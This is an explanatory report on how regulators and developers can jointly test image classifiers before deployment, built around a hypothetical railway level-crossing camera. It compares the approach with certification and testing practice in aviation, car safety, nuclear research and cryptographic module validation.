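# Joint government and industry testing of image classifiers before deployment: robustness, predictability and safety

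## What an image classifier does, how it fails, and who could test it

An image classifier is a trained computer model that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, usually with a score for each label. Hospitals use classifiers to sort scans, and carmakers use them to read road signs. A wrong label can injure people if it is used to control a train or aircraft or to choose a treatment, so the errors are worth finding before anyone relies on the classifier. Regulators and public laboratories can do part of this testing jointly with developers, sharing models, data, staff or money under an agreement.

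### A camera at a level crossing

A hypothetical camera watches a railway level crossing, where a road crosses the tracks at the same height. After the barriers come down, the camera takes a picture and a classifier labels the scene "clear" or "blocked". The signals hold the train if the label is "blocked" and may let it through if the label is "clear". A wrong "blocked" label delays the train by a few minutes, but a wrong "clear" label can lead to the train hitting a stalled car. The wrong "clear" label is therefore the dangerous error, meaning the one that can lead to harm.

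At many level crossings today, a person checks that the crossing is clear. The signaller at Helpston, near Peterborough in England, lowers the barriers, looks out of the signal-box windows for anyone still on the crossing, and presses a "crossing clear" control before setting a route for the train. *Near miss at Helpston manually controlled barrier level crossing, 21 October 2025* (2026), a report by British accident investigators, describes this routine. Another 136 crossings on Britain's main line have automatic obstacle detection, according to *Level crossings*, a guide from the British rail regulator, the Office of Rail and Road (ORR). A Network Rail design module in GlobalSpec's *Signalling Design Handbook* allows the signals at these crossings to clear once the barriers are fully down and the detector reports an empty crossing.

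People also make the dangerous error of reporting a crossing as safe when it isn't. RAIU, the Irish railway accident investigator, describes an operator who pressed "Crossing Clear" without having seen a person inside the barriers. The train went through, and the person was unhurt. In July 2025, a gatekeeper in Cuddalore, in southern India, allegedly told the station master that a gate was shut when it was open, and a train hit a school van and killed three children. Indian Railways now plans to use AI cameras to check such gates, according to Aaj Tak's *रेलवे का नया सेफ्टी प्लान... AI कैमरे रखेंगे क्रॉसिंग पर नजर*. A fair test would measure how often both the camera and a person doing the same job make this error.

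### Training and scores

Developers train an image classifier on labelled examples instead of programming it with rules for telling a car from a shadow. They gather pictures, people label each one, and an optimisation procedure adjusts the model's parameters (its internal numbers, often millions of them) until its labels match the human ones as often as possible. A low error rate on those same pictures is weak evidence that the model will label new ones correctly, because it may have fitted peculiarities of the training pictures, which engineers call overfitting.

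MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2021), a research centre funded by the US government, describes the usual way to choose and test a model. Developers hold back some of the training pictures, typically 10 to 20%, as validation data, to choose between versions of the model. A separate evaluator then measures the error rate on test data that the developer has never seen. If anyone tunes the model to the test data, those pictures become training data and the measured error tends to be too low.

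The scores need some care. Inside the model each label first gets a raw number, *z*, which can take any value. A standard last step, the softmax function, turns the raw numbers into scores between 0 and 1:

score("clear") = e^z(clear) / (e^z(clear) + e^z(blocked))

With raw numbers of 3 for "clear" and 0 for "blocked", the score for "clear" is about 20.1/21.1, or 0.95. This calculation doesn't use any measurement of how often the classifier is right. A score of 0.95 means a 95% chance only if someone has checked many scenes with scores near 0.95 and found that about 95% of them were really clear. Engineers then call the scores calibrated. The scores also add up to 1 whatever the picture shows, and the classifier has only two labels, so it still answers "clear" or "blocked" when snow covers the lens.

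The operator can require a higher score, such as 0.99, before accepting a "clear" result. This changes some wrong "clear" results to "blocked", but it also stops more trains unnecessarily.

### Why an inspector has nothing to read

An inspector can trace each rule in ordinary software back to a written requirement. *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (2021) contrasts this "coded" logic with the "learned" logic of a trained model, whose inner workings are hard to interpret. An inspector could read every parameter of the crossing classifier and still not know how it would label a man in a grey coat on a grey road.

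It is also hard to write down what an image classifier is required to do. According to *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2016), it should ideally assign the label that a human would, which is not a formal specification in the usual sense. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) considers this problem in relation to ISO 26262, the safety standard for electronics in road vehicles. The standard assumes a complete statement of what each component must do, and nobody has one for recognising a pedestrian. A training set cannot replace that statement because it covers only its own examples, while a specification covers every possible input, of which there may be infinitely many.

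How much this matters is debatable. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) suggests that perception may be "inherently unspecifiable" and that the standard should relax its demand for a specification in such cases. But it also points out that parts of the development can be specified. For instance, developers can write down what data they need, and inspectors can check the data against those requirements.

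*Obstacle Detection at Level Crossings under Adverse Weather Conditions* (Yan and Bengtsson, 2026) reports that Swedish draft regulations would require a detector to find any human-sized object on the track and ignore paper debris or lying snow. This is a good requirement for the crossing, but it does not translate into a requirement about pixels. A camera also gives no information on what an object is made of, so a harmless cardboard box and a steel crate of the same size and colour may look alike. *CAMUS* (2019) proposes generating the images in a simulator, where the number and position of pedestrians are explicit settings, and stating the requirement in terms of those settings. This makes the requirement precise, but leaves open whether the simulated crossing resembles the real one.

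### Accuracy, robustness, predictability and safety

Accuracy is the share of images that get the right label. Suppose camera A labels 10,000 scenes, of which 200 show an obstacle, and gets 50 wrong. Its accuracy is 99.5%. If all 50 errors are obstacles labelled "clear", it has missed a quarter of the obstacles. A program that labelled every scene "clear" would have an accuracy of 98%.

Reports from the field can also leave out missed detections. The head of Infrabel, which runs Belgium's tracks, said a trial of smart cameras at level crossings produced about 20 detections a month at each crossing and that "no detection was wrong", according to The Brussels Times' *Smart cameras planned for 70 Belgian level crossings this year*. That means there were no reported false alarms, but someone would have to check the footage that triggered no detection to find out what the cameras missed.

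A classifier is robust to the extent that it stays accurate when images change in ways that should not affect the label. For example, an image of a stalled car should get the same label with or without raindrops on the lens. If accuracy drops from 99% on dry days to 80% on wet ones, the classifier is not robust to rain. A classifier can be robust and still unsafe, for example if it overlooks people lying on the rails equally often in sun, rain and fog.

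Predictability is how well people can tell in advance where, how often and on which images a classifier will be wrong. Camera B misclassifies 600 of the 10,000 scenes, an accuracy of 94%, and 40 of those errors are wrong "clears". The operator knows from earlier tests that all 40 happen in fog, so it installs a visibility meter and sends staff to check the crossing in person whenever there is fog. As long as the meter works and the pattern holds, none of the 40 wrong "clears" is passed on to a train. This makes Camera B safer to use than the other camera, even though it is less accurate.

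Testing alone can't easily provide such foresight, because testers learn how a system performs in a situation only after they have encountered or staged it. *CAMUS* cites a fatal crash of a partly self-driving car whose camera failed to distinguish a white truck from a bright sky.

Safety depends on the whole system around the classifier, because the same mistake by the same model can do quite different harm in different places. *Using AI to Detect Blocked Railroad Grade Crossings* (TxDOT, 2024) describes a camera system that the state transport department runs in Nolanville, Texas. It has nearly the same two outputs as the hypothetical system, "crossing open" and "crossing blocked", but the obstacle is a standing train, and the output goes to a web page for drivers and emergency services. A wrong "open" there might delay an ambulance, but it cannot let a train proceed onto a crossing where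 there is a person.

Public laboratories have mostly measured accuracy and robustness. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Measurement and Evaluation* (2021), a draft from the US standards institute, says that the institute's past evaluations focused on these two properties and that safety is challenging to measure, partly because people mean so many things by the word.

### Four sources of failure

Dangerous scenes are rare, so a training set that mirrors ordinary traffic contains few examples of them. Yan and Bengtsson note that a single-camera system cannot detect kinds of object that nobody labelled in training. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Using AI-Powered Camera Technology to Improve Grade Crossing Safety* (2026) reports that Wi-Tronix, a company that trains models on video from locomotives, finds footage of people in front of trains particularly hard to gather.

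Distribution shift is a difference between the images a classifier was built or tested on and those it processes in use. Wi-Tronix piloted its check for broken crossing gates at 50 crossings and is now retraining its models for the varied scenery at about 8,000 crossings. Shift can also happen at a single site, when winter comes or a new streetlight is installed.

A classifier can also depend on an incidental cue, a feature that happens to appear with the label in the training pictures. If a developer staged every "blocked" picture on one sunny afternoon, the classifier might depend on the long shadows as much as on the cars. Test pictures from the same afternoon would not expose the fault.

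Someone can also deliberately change an image, or an object in front of the camera, so that the classifier mislabels it. The result is called an adversarial example. An attacker with access to the training process can instead plant a hidden behaviour, called a Trojan. NIST helps run a public competition to detect Trojans.

### What each party knows

The developer knows where the training pictures came from, which earlier versions failed and what changed between them, but it may know little about railways. Wi-Tronix's director of AI said that her company's federal grant brought "more value than just funding" because it came with experts who explained the regulations and how railroads operate. The developer also has a strong interest in passing the test, so MIT Lincoln Laboratory advises against letting a developer's assessment replace an independent one.

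A public laboratory builds and runs tests but does not approve products. It is skilled at measurement and can compare systems from rival companies that would never show each other their models. NIST began with fingerprint matching in the late 1960s and has since run hundreds of evaluations on thousands of systems. Some of these evaluations used sequestered test sets, which a neutral party keeps and never shows to the developers. A laboratory usually lacks knowledge of the particular crossing.

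The regulator has an overview of accidents and risks across the network, and it knows what the law requires. In Britain a railway must reduce risk so far as is reasonably practicable, which means taking a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk. ORR's *Principles for managing level crossing safety* (2021) gives no figure for "grossly" and leaves it to judgement site by site. A laboratory therefore cannot look up the pass mark for a crossing camera, and somebody has to argue for one.

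The operator (the railway company and its signallers) knows the site and the daily routine, but managers may not know everything the signallers do. At Helpston, a signaller's use of an emergency override for the barriers led to a near miss with a freight train. Records show 183 uses of the override in about eight months, nearly all by the same person, and managers were unaware of the local habit behind them. *Comprehensive rebriefing process undertaken*, a case from CIRAS, the confidential reporting service for transport workers, describes staff reports that signallers were responding to obstacle-detector alarms by trial and error. In another CIRAS case, *Level crossing safety risks*, staff worried that a poor camera could leave people on a crossing unseen, and Network Rail replaced it. A joint project that talks only to head office would miss problems like these.

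The last group is the people who use the crossing. They carry most of the risk. Excluding suicides, 61 of them died on Britain's main line in the ten years to March 2023. ORR stresses how much they differ in age, eyesight, hearing, mobility and familiarity with crossings. A wheelchair user knows where the wheels catch, and a farmer knows how a nervous herd reacts when the lights start flashing. Engineers who have never seen these situations are unlikely to stage them for a test set.

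### Evaluation and certification

NIST defines an evaluation as a self-contained set of experiments, including the task, data, metrics, results and analysis. An evaluation of the classifier at the crossing might report that it labelled 3 of 4,000 blocked scenes "clear" for a specific camera, set of sites and range of weather. How much that figure can be trusted depends on the size and make-up of the test set.

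Certification is an authority's formal approval of a product for a stated use. It rests on evaluations but needs a further judgement: whether 3 in 4,000 is tolerable given the number of trains, the speed of the line and whatever else stands between a wrong label and a collision. It also fixes the operating conditions, the stated places, cameras, weather and users that the approval covers. (A robustness certificate, despite its name, is a mathematical guarantee about one image and permits nothing.)

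Theory is weakest on how perception errors affect the safety of a whole system. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) calls this an unsolved problem that certification has to settle. A French working group with partners from aviation, carmaking and rail listed seven challenges in its *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021). Test figures can help directly with robustness, but two of the others, specifiability and explainability, would remain even if every figure were excellent.

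The same office can hold both roles. In the US defence process that MIT Lincoln Laboratory describes, the developer revises the model until the evaluator is satisfied, and the model then goes into service. For British level crossings, by contrast, ORR makes level crossing orders, legal documents that set out the minimum protective equipment for a crossing and how to operate and maintain it. An order covers the crossing and does not certify a product. Railway Gazette reports that, under revised guidance, upgrades to obstacle-detection equipment no longer have to go through the order process. It is unclear whether replacing a detector with a camera classifier would count as an upgrade. If it did, an evaluation might be the main outside check on the classifier before it goes into service.

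## How aviation, road safety, nuclear power and cryptography share testing between state and industry

Regulators of other risky products decided long ago how much testing to leave to industry, and their decisions differ. The table shows how government and industry usually divide the work in the United States for aircraft, car crash safety, nuclear plant research and cryptographic modules, which are the parts of a product that encrypt data.

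| | Who writes the standard | Who runs the tests | Who pays | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | The regulator, with joint committees working out methods | Mostly the manufacturer | Mostly the manufacturer | The regulator, or manufacturer's staff acting for it |
| Cars | The regulator | The manufacturer before sale; government and insurers afterwards | Whoever runs the test | The manufacturer, though the regulator can order a recall |
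| Nuclear research | The regulator, with engineering societies | Either side, or both together | Each side pays its own costs | The regulator alone |
| Cryptographic modules | A government institute | A private laboratory | The vendor | A government programme |

### Aircraft: checks by the manufacturer's own staff

An airliner needs a type certificate, the regulator's approval of its design, before it can carry passengers. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) writes the design rules, and committees of engineers from manufacturers and public authorities work out much of the detail on how to meet them. For the 737 MAX, Boeing chose to follow a guideline of this kind for developing complex aircraft systems, from the engineering society SAE International.

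The FAA also lets some manufacturers check their own work. A unit of Boeing employees can declare, on the FAA's behalf, that part of a design complies with the rules. Boeing pays these employees and an FAA office oversees them. Most aviation authorities delegate in a similar way because it gives them access to far more expertise than they have on staff.

Two 737 MAX airliners crashed less than five months apart in 2018 and 2019. All 346 people on board died, and the type was grounded for 20 months, NBC Bay Area reported. Both crashes involved MCAS, flight-control software that can push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail. *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) traces how the FAA approved MCAS. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a team from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign authorities, wrote the report.

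Boeing first designed MCAS for high-speed turns, then modified it to act at low speed too, which made a fairly mild function much more forceful. Boeing did not consistently update the safety assessments it sent to the FAA or identify how the change might add to the pilots' workload. During certification, the description of MCAS was removed from the draft operating manual for pilots, so the FAA board that judges training needs was not fully aware of the function. Boeing's analysis also assumed that pilots would respond to heavy control forces by immediately re-trimming the aircraft, but the crews' actions on the accident flights did not match that assumption.

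*Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, an audit by the US transport department's inspector general, found that the FAA and Boeing followed the established process, yet the FAA did not completely understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing and the FAA also correctly applied the rule for changed designs, but that the rule did not adequately cover how multiple changes add up and interact. The rule lets a manufacturer leave unaffected parts of an older aircraft unassessed, and some of the requirements for the MAX dated from 1967.

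The review team thought that a regulator can safely delegate a great deal if it stays engaged. But the FAA's oversight office had too few specialists, and some of its engineers had limited knowledge of key technical parts of the aircraft. The FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's plans for certifying it were adequate. The team also heard of undue pressure on the Boeing employees acting for the FAA, which more FAA engineers would not have removed.

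A regulator can also lose its independence in tests it runs itself. Staff of the Senate Commerce Committee began an investigation after whistleblowers contacted them in April 2019. They concluded that Boeing had inappropriately influenced an FAA simulator test of how fast pilots react to an MCAS failure. The FAA ran that test during recertification, after both crashes had given it strong reason to be careful.

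Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. It requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including details of systems that move the flight controls without a command from the pilot. It also gives the FAA a say in which of the manufacturers' employees may act on the agency's behalf, and forbids their supervisors to interfere with that work. Two months later, the House Transportation Committee Democrats (2021) were still pressing the FAA to implement the act "without delay". The Department of Transportation's inspector general (DOT OIG) made 14 recommendations, all of which the FAA accepted, but found it unclear whether the agency could spot the next high-risk problem at Boeing through its oversight. *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight, urges further reform* (Gates, 2021) quotes the audit's conclusion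 that "much work remains".

### Cars: tests that everyone knows in advance

American carmakers certify that their own cars meet safety standards written by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, and they do not need the government to approve a car's crash safety before they sell it. The agency then buys some cars from dealers, tests them, and can order a recall if they fail. It also publishes star ratings from its own crash tests. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, publishes ratings from tests of its own design.

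Crash test procedures are public, including the speed and the shape of the barrier, so engineers can design for them. In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety began a test in which only the front corner on the driver's side hits the barrier, and manufacturers strengthened their cars for it. In 2016 the institute ran the same test on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that had good ratings on the driver's side. Only one did well enough for a good rating. The manufacturers had not cheated, but they had improved what the test measured, and in most of these cars the passenger had gained less protection than the driver.

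Volkswagen cheated on exhaust emissions tests. Emissions rules are stricter about timing than crash rules, because the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has to issue a certificate before a car goes on sale, though it relies largely on the manufacturer's own results. In the standard test, the car stands on rollers in a laboratory and follows a fixed pattern of speeds. According to the EPA's notice of violation of 18 September 2015, Volkswagen's software recognised this pattern from the position of the steering wheel, the speed, the running time of the engine and the air pressure. The software ran the emission controls fully during a test but weakened them on the road, where the cars emitted 10 to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

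Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the difference in 2014 by putting measuring equipment in the cars and driving them on ordinary roads. They were working for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit group, and had no part in certifying the cars. Volkswagen blamed technical faults for more than a year. It admitted to the software only when the EPA and the Californian regulator made clear that they would not certify its 2016 diesel models without an explanation.

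### Nuclear power: shared data, separate conclusions

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses nuclear plants. Much of the industry's research comes from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), an industry-funded non-profit. Both need the same expensive experiments on subjects such as fires, ageing cables and cracked metal. When the NRC's commissioners considered more joint research in the 1990s, they wanted their staff to weigh independence and public perception as well as the legal consequences (NRC, 1997). The NRC and EPRI signed their first agreement in 1997 and have renewed it several times.

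The 2021 version, the NRC's *Memorandum of Understanding*, lets the NRC and EPRI plan experiments, share results and check together that the data are sound. But they "shall not jointly derive any conclusions", and the NRC must work out alone what the results imply for its rules. EPRI may not suggest that the NRC endorses a study unless the NRC agrees in writing. Either side can leave a project with 30 days' notice, and the other may continue without it.

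The parties can also protect trade secrets. If they set up an electronic reading room, staff can read documents there but cannot print, save or download them. EPRI also licenses its accident-simulation software, MAAP, to the NRC at no charge. Nine named NRC employees may use it, and only to compare its results with those of another program, MELCOR, or to check what power companies submit. In a joint project on the level-crossing camera, named inspectors could likewise run the developer's classifier for stated purposes without receiving a copy to keep.

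The agreement has a clause on artificial intelligence that lists possible joint work on shared data sets and on the robustness of AI in maintenance, materials inspection and other tasks. The list is not evidence that anyone has finished such a test. This part of the agreement ran until 30 September 2026, with an option to extend it.

No scandal on the scale of the 737 MAX or Volkswagen has been linked to this arrangement, but that is limited reassurance because the agreement produces research and does not approve any plant. It has three likely weaknesses. Any error in the shared data will carry into both sides' separate analyses. Outsiders have little chance to notice, because meetings are generally closed to the public when they involve proprietary information. And a regulator can draw its own conclusions only if it employs people who are able to. The NRC's research office had about $41.5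 million and funding for 197 full-time staff in 2021, according to RadWaste Monitor. Few rail regulators could commit comparable resources to a camera trial.

### Cryptographic modules: private laboratories and a government queue

The government program for testing encryption is probably the closest precedent for a standing test service. NIST runs the program with the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security so that both governments can trust the encryption in the products they buy. More than 1,000 validated modules are currently active, according to NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* (2016), a page it keeps up to date.

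NIST's *Modules In Process* sets out the steps for certifying a cryptographic module. The vendor signs a contract with an independent, government-accredited laboratory. The laboratory tests the module against a published list of requirements and sends its results to the government programme with a signed recommendation. Government reviewers read the documents and send comments to the laboratory, which answers them and does more testing if necessary. After a final joint check, the module gets a certificate number.

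A laboratory that depends on vendors for its income has a reason to please them. Accreditation and the second review by officials both counteract this incentive. The delays built up at the second review, because reviewers had to read hundreds of pages for each module. Celi, Calis and colleagues acknowledge in *Automation of the NIST Cryptographic Module Validation Program* that the review has had trouble keeping up with the number of modules and the speed of software releases.

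At a public meeting in early 2026, the programme's manager, David Hawes, said that the last 30 validations had taken 348 days on average and that the backlog had fallen from nearly two years in 2020 to about six months (CyberScoop, *NIST officials detail impact of staff cuts on encryption and other priorities*, 2026). The backlog fell even though the NIST laboratory that houses the programme had lost about 89 employees within a year, and Hawes thought the queue would be much shorter if they had stayed.

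By the end of November the wait for a reviewer had become short for most newcomers. There were 181 modules on NIST's *Modules In Process List* (2026) of 30 November, down from about 200 in early September according to sec-certs' *Modules In Process*, an independent tracker. NIST identifies 172 of the 181. A count of those entries gives the following picture:

- 13 were waiting for a review to start. Nine of them had reached this stage within the previous five weeks, and the other four, all from one maker of memory chips, had been there since 2025.
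- 88 were with the government reviewers, either for a first review or for a decision on the laboratory's answers.
- 65 were waiting for the laboratory to answer comments or resubmit documents.
- 6 were at the payment stage or in the final check.

More than a third of the modules were therefore waiting for someone outside the government, so hiring more reviewers would not have advanced them. The dates on the list refer only to each module's current stage, so they cannot replace the 348-day average as a measure of the whole process.

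Individual cases show how long the stages take in total. An Intel module spent at least 341 days on the list up to May 2026, 250 of them before review began, according to sec-certs' *Intel FNIC Control Plane Cryptographic Module*. SafeLogic submitted a module on 19 May 2026 and hoped for a certificate by the end of the year (Archer 2026, *CryptoComply 140-3 FIPS Provider with PQC Submitted to CMVP*), but six months later it was still exchanging comments. Users can wait even longer. Hurst (2026), in *When can regulated systems move to post-quantum cryptography?*, counts about 19 months between the release of a new version of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, and the certificate for its validated module. That version contained algorithms meant to resist quantum computers, so regulated users waited that long for better protection that others already had.

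A long queue can also weaken the check itself. In February 2024 the programme decided to give provisional validations to modules submitted before that year, because the queue was causing problems. By then, only 19 modules had completed validation under the new standard, according to Corsec's *Resolution on the CMVP’s FIPS 140 Queue*.

The certificate also covers only one version of one module in one configuration, which is less than many buyers assume. An unsigned blog post, 808bits' *FIPS 140-3 is not a security guarantee, and auditors know it* (2026), lists several validated modules that turned out to have serious flaws. One was a certified security key that was weaker than the consumer model because the self-tests that certification required had introduced a fault. The blog is a weak source for the details, but it is right to distinguish a validated module from a secure product.

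### Do these precedents apply to a trained classifier?

This experience may apply only partly to image classifiers, because it comes largely from products that engineers understand much better. Engineers can write down what such a product must do, trace each part of the design back to a requirement, and predict failures from known physics, though not every precedent relies on all three.

Encryption has the clearest requirements. A standard encryption algorithm has one correct output for a given key and message, so a laboratory can check every bit. For a photograph of a level crossing, the only reference is the label that a person gives it, so the laboratory has to estimate from a sample how often the classifier is right.

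The loss of traceability is greater. An engineer who changes a function like MCAS can list the other systems, manuals and pilot tasks that the change affects, although Boeing failed to do this fully. If a developer retrains the crossing classifier on 500 new pictures of snow, all of its parameters may change, and so may its labels for scenes on dry summer days. An inspector could not find out from any document which labels would change. The developer can record each version, its training pictures and its test results, which makes the classifier's history traceable but not its reasoning. Aviation's recent projects on neural networks are asking, among other questions, what else might replace design tracing.

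Physics lets engineers reason from one test to conditions they have not tested. A car that hits a barrier at 35 miles per hour has about 23% less energy to absorb than at 40, because the energy grows with the square of the speed. No comparable law predicts how a classifier's accuracy changes with the thickness of fog. A classifier that works in thick fog may fail in thin fog, perhaps because few of its training pictures showed thin fog.

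The lack of such laws also makes backup systems harder to assess. Suppose two detectors at the crossing each miss 1 obstacle in 1,000. If their misses are independent, both will miss the same obstacle about once in a million cases. But if a tenth of each detector's misses have a cause that makes both fail, both will miss the same obstacle about once in 10,000 cases, a hundred times as often. With conventional equipment, engineers can look for a shared cable or power supply. Two classifiers may miss the same obstacles because their developers trained them on similar pictures, and engineers may not discover this until they test both on the same scenes.

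Still, the FAA approved the 737 MAX with its flaws, although the aircraft had written requirements, a documented design and well-understood aerodynamics. The failure came largely from gaps in the regulator's knowledge and from an assumption about how surprised pilots would behave, which physics could not settle. Medical device trials test this kind of assumption by watching real users. Volkswagen's engine was also well understood. The lessons about organisation therefore do not depend on a product being easy to understand, but they may do less good with a classifier. An independent engineer with all the documents on MCAS could have followed the change through the aircraft, while even full access to a classifier would leave an inspector to learn most of what matters by testing it.

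Independent judgement is the easiest of these lessons to apply. The railway regulator and the developer could collect pictures together, agree on the labels and share the results, then write separate conclusions, as the NRC and EPRI do. The regulator would need at least a few engineers who could rerun the tests and argue with the developer about them. It should also find out whether the people doing the checks, including its own, are under pressure.

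Incident reports may be worth more for classifiers than for most equipment, because a classifier that misses a man in a grey coat will be prone to the same mistake wherever the same version is in use, while a worn barrier motor affects only one crossing. The FAA ordered new instructions for pilots nine days after the first MAX crash on 29 October 2018, but a second MAX crashed in March 2019. The Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended that the FAA re-examine how it assesses risk and takes interim action after a fatal accident, and that it share as much safety information as possible with other countries. For cameras, that would mean telling every operator of the same version about a dangerous error, ideally after a near miss, before anyone is hurt.

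Unpredictable tests matter even if the developer is honest. Volkswagen had to write special software to recognise its test, but a classifier can become tuned to a predictable test without anyone intending it. If the developer knows that the testers always use a red hatchback and a shop-window dummy, it will naturally collect pictures of both, and the score will rise faster than safety does. The testers can publish the hazards and the scoring method, so that the developer knows what to aim for, and keep the scenes secret. They also need to do some checks on trains and roads in ordinary use, since West Virginia's researchers found on the road what laboratory tests had missed.

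Controlling changes is harder. The MAX shows the danger of changing a function without updating its safety assessment. Retraining a classifier can affect any label, so there is a good case for treating each retrained version as a new product. However, a developer that retrains every three months would finish almost four versions during one 348-day validation of the kind seen in encryption. Approvals can also lapse when the product has not changed. According to *FIPS 140-2 Sunset* (Ivezic, 2026), certificates under the previous encryption standard moved to a historical list on 21 September 2026. If classifiers were validated this way, a railway would have to choose between an approved classifier with known faults and a newer one that nobody outside the developer had checked, unless the regulator had agreed beforehand which changes need only a short retest.

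## Setting up the project: parties, access, data and publication

Before testing starts, the regulator and the developer should agree on what the tests are for, who takes part, what the testers may see, who keeps the images, who may publish, who pays, what happens after a bad result, and which changes to the classifier need only a short retest. These points are easier to agree on early, while neither side knows whether the results will embarrass it.

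### What the project is for

A joint project can serve research, comparison or approval. In a research project, the partners want to learn how to build or test a classifier, and they can change both the model and the tests as they go. A failure does the developer little harm, so the developer has less reason to hide weak spots. The European and American aviation regulators chose this form for their research contracts on cameras that find runways. However, buyers learn little about any finished product from such a project.

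A comparison puts rival products through the same test. NIST runs its face recognition evaluations partly to help government and law enforcement agencies decide where and how to use the technology. Comparisons help buyers choose a product and help developers see how far behind they are. They don't establish that the top product is good enough to use, since even the best of ten crossing cameras may miss too many people.

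An approval test determines whether a specific version of the classifier may do a specific job at specific crossings, which is the question that matters most to the railway. The test needs a fixed version, stated operating conditions and a pass mark. It also gives the developer the strongest reason to reveal only what it must.

The right form depends partly on how mature the technology is. In NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Measurement and Evaluation Workshop Summary*, on a 2021 workshop, Mark Przybocki of NIST lists forms ranging from challenge problems to a permanent leaderboard. For the level-crossing camera, the partners could spend one winter on research and then freeze a version for an approval test, which would need new pictures.

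### Who takes part

Almost anyone can enter NIST's face recognition tests. Companies, research institutes and universities sign an agreement and send in their software. In the one-to-one test, the software checks whether two photos show the same person. Between 2017 and September 2022, 296 developers submitted 814 algorithms to this test, according to Biometric Update's *What is the FRVT*.

Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* put the number of algorithms in the evaluation at more than 350 in March 2026, while the vendor Neurotechnology counts 451 developers in NIST's summary table. Neither figure necessarily means that interest has fallen since 2022, because NIST moves a developer's older algorithms off its main listing when it receives new ones.

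Face recognition software compares photos and scores their similarity instead of choosing a label, so it is not strictly image classification. The way NIST organises its face recognition tests is relevant to classifiers, unlike the error rates.

Open entry gives buyers a wide choice and makes it hard for established firms to keep newcomers out, but a closed group can share more. In KI Absicherung, a German project that ran from 2019 to 2022 with money from the federal economics ministry, carmakers worked with suppliers and research institutes on a safety case for networks that detect pedestrians. These networks output a position in the picture as well as a label. The partners produced synthetic images, methods for measuring weaknesses and an open-access book. Rivals could probably be frank with each other partly because they were not seeking approval for a product.

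If the railway has already chosen its camera, a small group of the developer, the regulator, a public laboratory and the operator is enough, along with some signallers and people who use the crossing. If it hasn't, it would learn more about the available cameras by opening the project to any developer.

### What the testers may see

Testers can ask for three levels of access, and each higher level includes the one before it.

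| Access | What testers can find out | What it costs the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | How often the classifier is wrong, and how this changes with weather or site | Very little |
| Scores | Whether the scores are calibrated, and how the errors change if the operator requires a higher score | Little, although a large number of scores can help someone copy the model |
| Parameters and training pictures | Whether stronger attacks succeed, whether training and test pictures overlap, and which incidental cues the training pictures contain | A risk to trade secrets and to the privacy of people in the pictures |

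NIST's face tests use the middle level. Developers send compiled software. *Face Recognition Vendor Test Ongoing Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) calls this a "black-box recognition engine". NIST first runs it on a few validation images to check that it gives the same outputs as on the developer's own machines. Without this check, nobody could be sure that the test covered the right software. The software must not contact any server, since it could then send the test images to the developer or fetch answers from outside. If it tries, NIST stops all tests for that developer and deletes the developer's test reports.

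Black-box testing resembles real use, because customers mostly run such software as delivered. It is enough to measure an error rate, but it is a poor way to find out why errors happen. If the crossing camera misses 12 people and most of them are wearing grey, the testers can only guess that grey clothing was rare in the training pictures. They would need access to those pictures to count how often it appears.

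Some participants in NIST's 2021 workshop wanted third parties to be able to do "glass-box" testing, in which testers examine the inside of a system and design their tests accordingly. Under a less demanding proposal published by the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, government agencies would send a test centre an information packet with each model they buy, covering its purpose, its designers, the source of its training data and the groups of people it affects. This may suit a small railway regulator best, because reading a description of the training data takes far less skill than analysing millions of parameters, though the regulator would have to trust the description.

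The partners should settle access early, because testers may be unable to add it later. Chad Bieber, of the US defence department's AI office, told an Air Force workshop in 2022 that testers cannot simply add measuring points to a finished AI system, because doing so might change how the software operates. The National Academies' *Testing, Evaluating, and Assessing Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Systems Under Operational Conditions* (2023) summarises the discussion.

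A public body can also give developers access to its test tools, which is the idea behind JATIC, the US defence department's programme for shared software to test vision models. According to *Adversarial AI Testing & Evaluation*, IBM worked with JATIC to extend its own open-source toolbox for measuring and improving a model's resistance to attack, with an emphasis on drones and surveillance. DARPA's GARD programme has published tools for a similar purpose. Jane Pinelis, who then led AI assurance at the defence department's AI office, told the Air Force workshop that the office tried to keep such tools available to industry but did not share its test data.

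This division makes sense for the crossing project too. The developer could run the public laboratory's rain and blur tests on its own pictures every night and fix the obvious faults before the formal test. However, a fault in a shared tool affects everyone who uses it. Chuck Howell of MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, pointed out at the NIST workshop that aviation requires engineers to show that their test tools are fit for the job, and that tools for analysing AI models often fall short under such scrutiny.

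### Who keeps the images

If the developer keeps the test images, testing is quick and cheap, and the images never leave the company. But outsiders have to trust that nobody used them for training. NIST avoids this problem by keeping the images itself. In its one-to-many test, software searches for a face in a large collection. NIST reports that the main dataset for one edition had 26.6 million portraits of 12.3 million people, and that developers had no access to it. NIST also tests on images of child exploitation, which could not go to developers in any case because possessing them is illegal in most countries.

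Even hidden images become less useful if a developer can submit a new version every week and keep the one with the best score. NIST therefore limits each developer to one submission every four months in its main face recognition tests (*Face Technology Evaluations*, 2016, updated 2025).

The partners can also divide the images into a development set and a test set. In FERET, an early face recognition evaluation, NIST gave researchers the development set and kept the test set. The crossing project could give the developer 2,000 scenes and keep 8,000 for testing. The two sets should come from different crossings, or the same parked van might appear in both.

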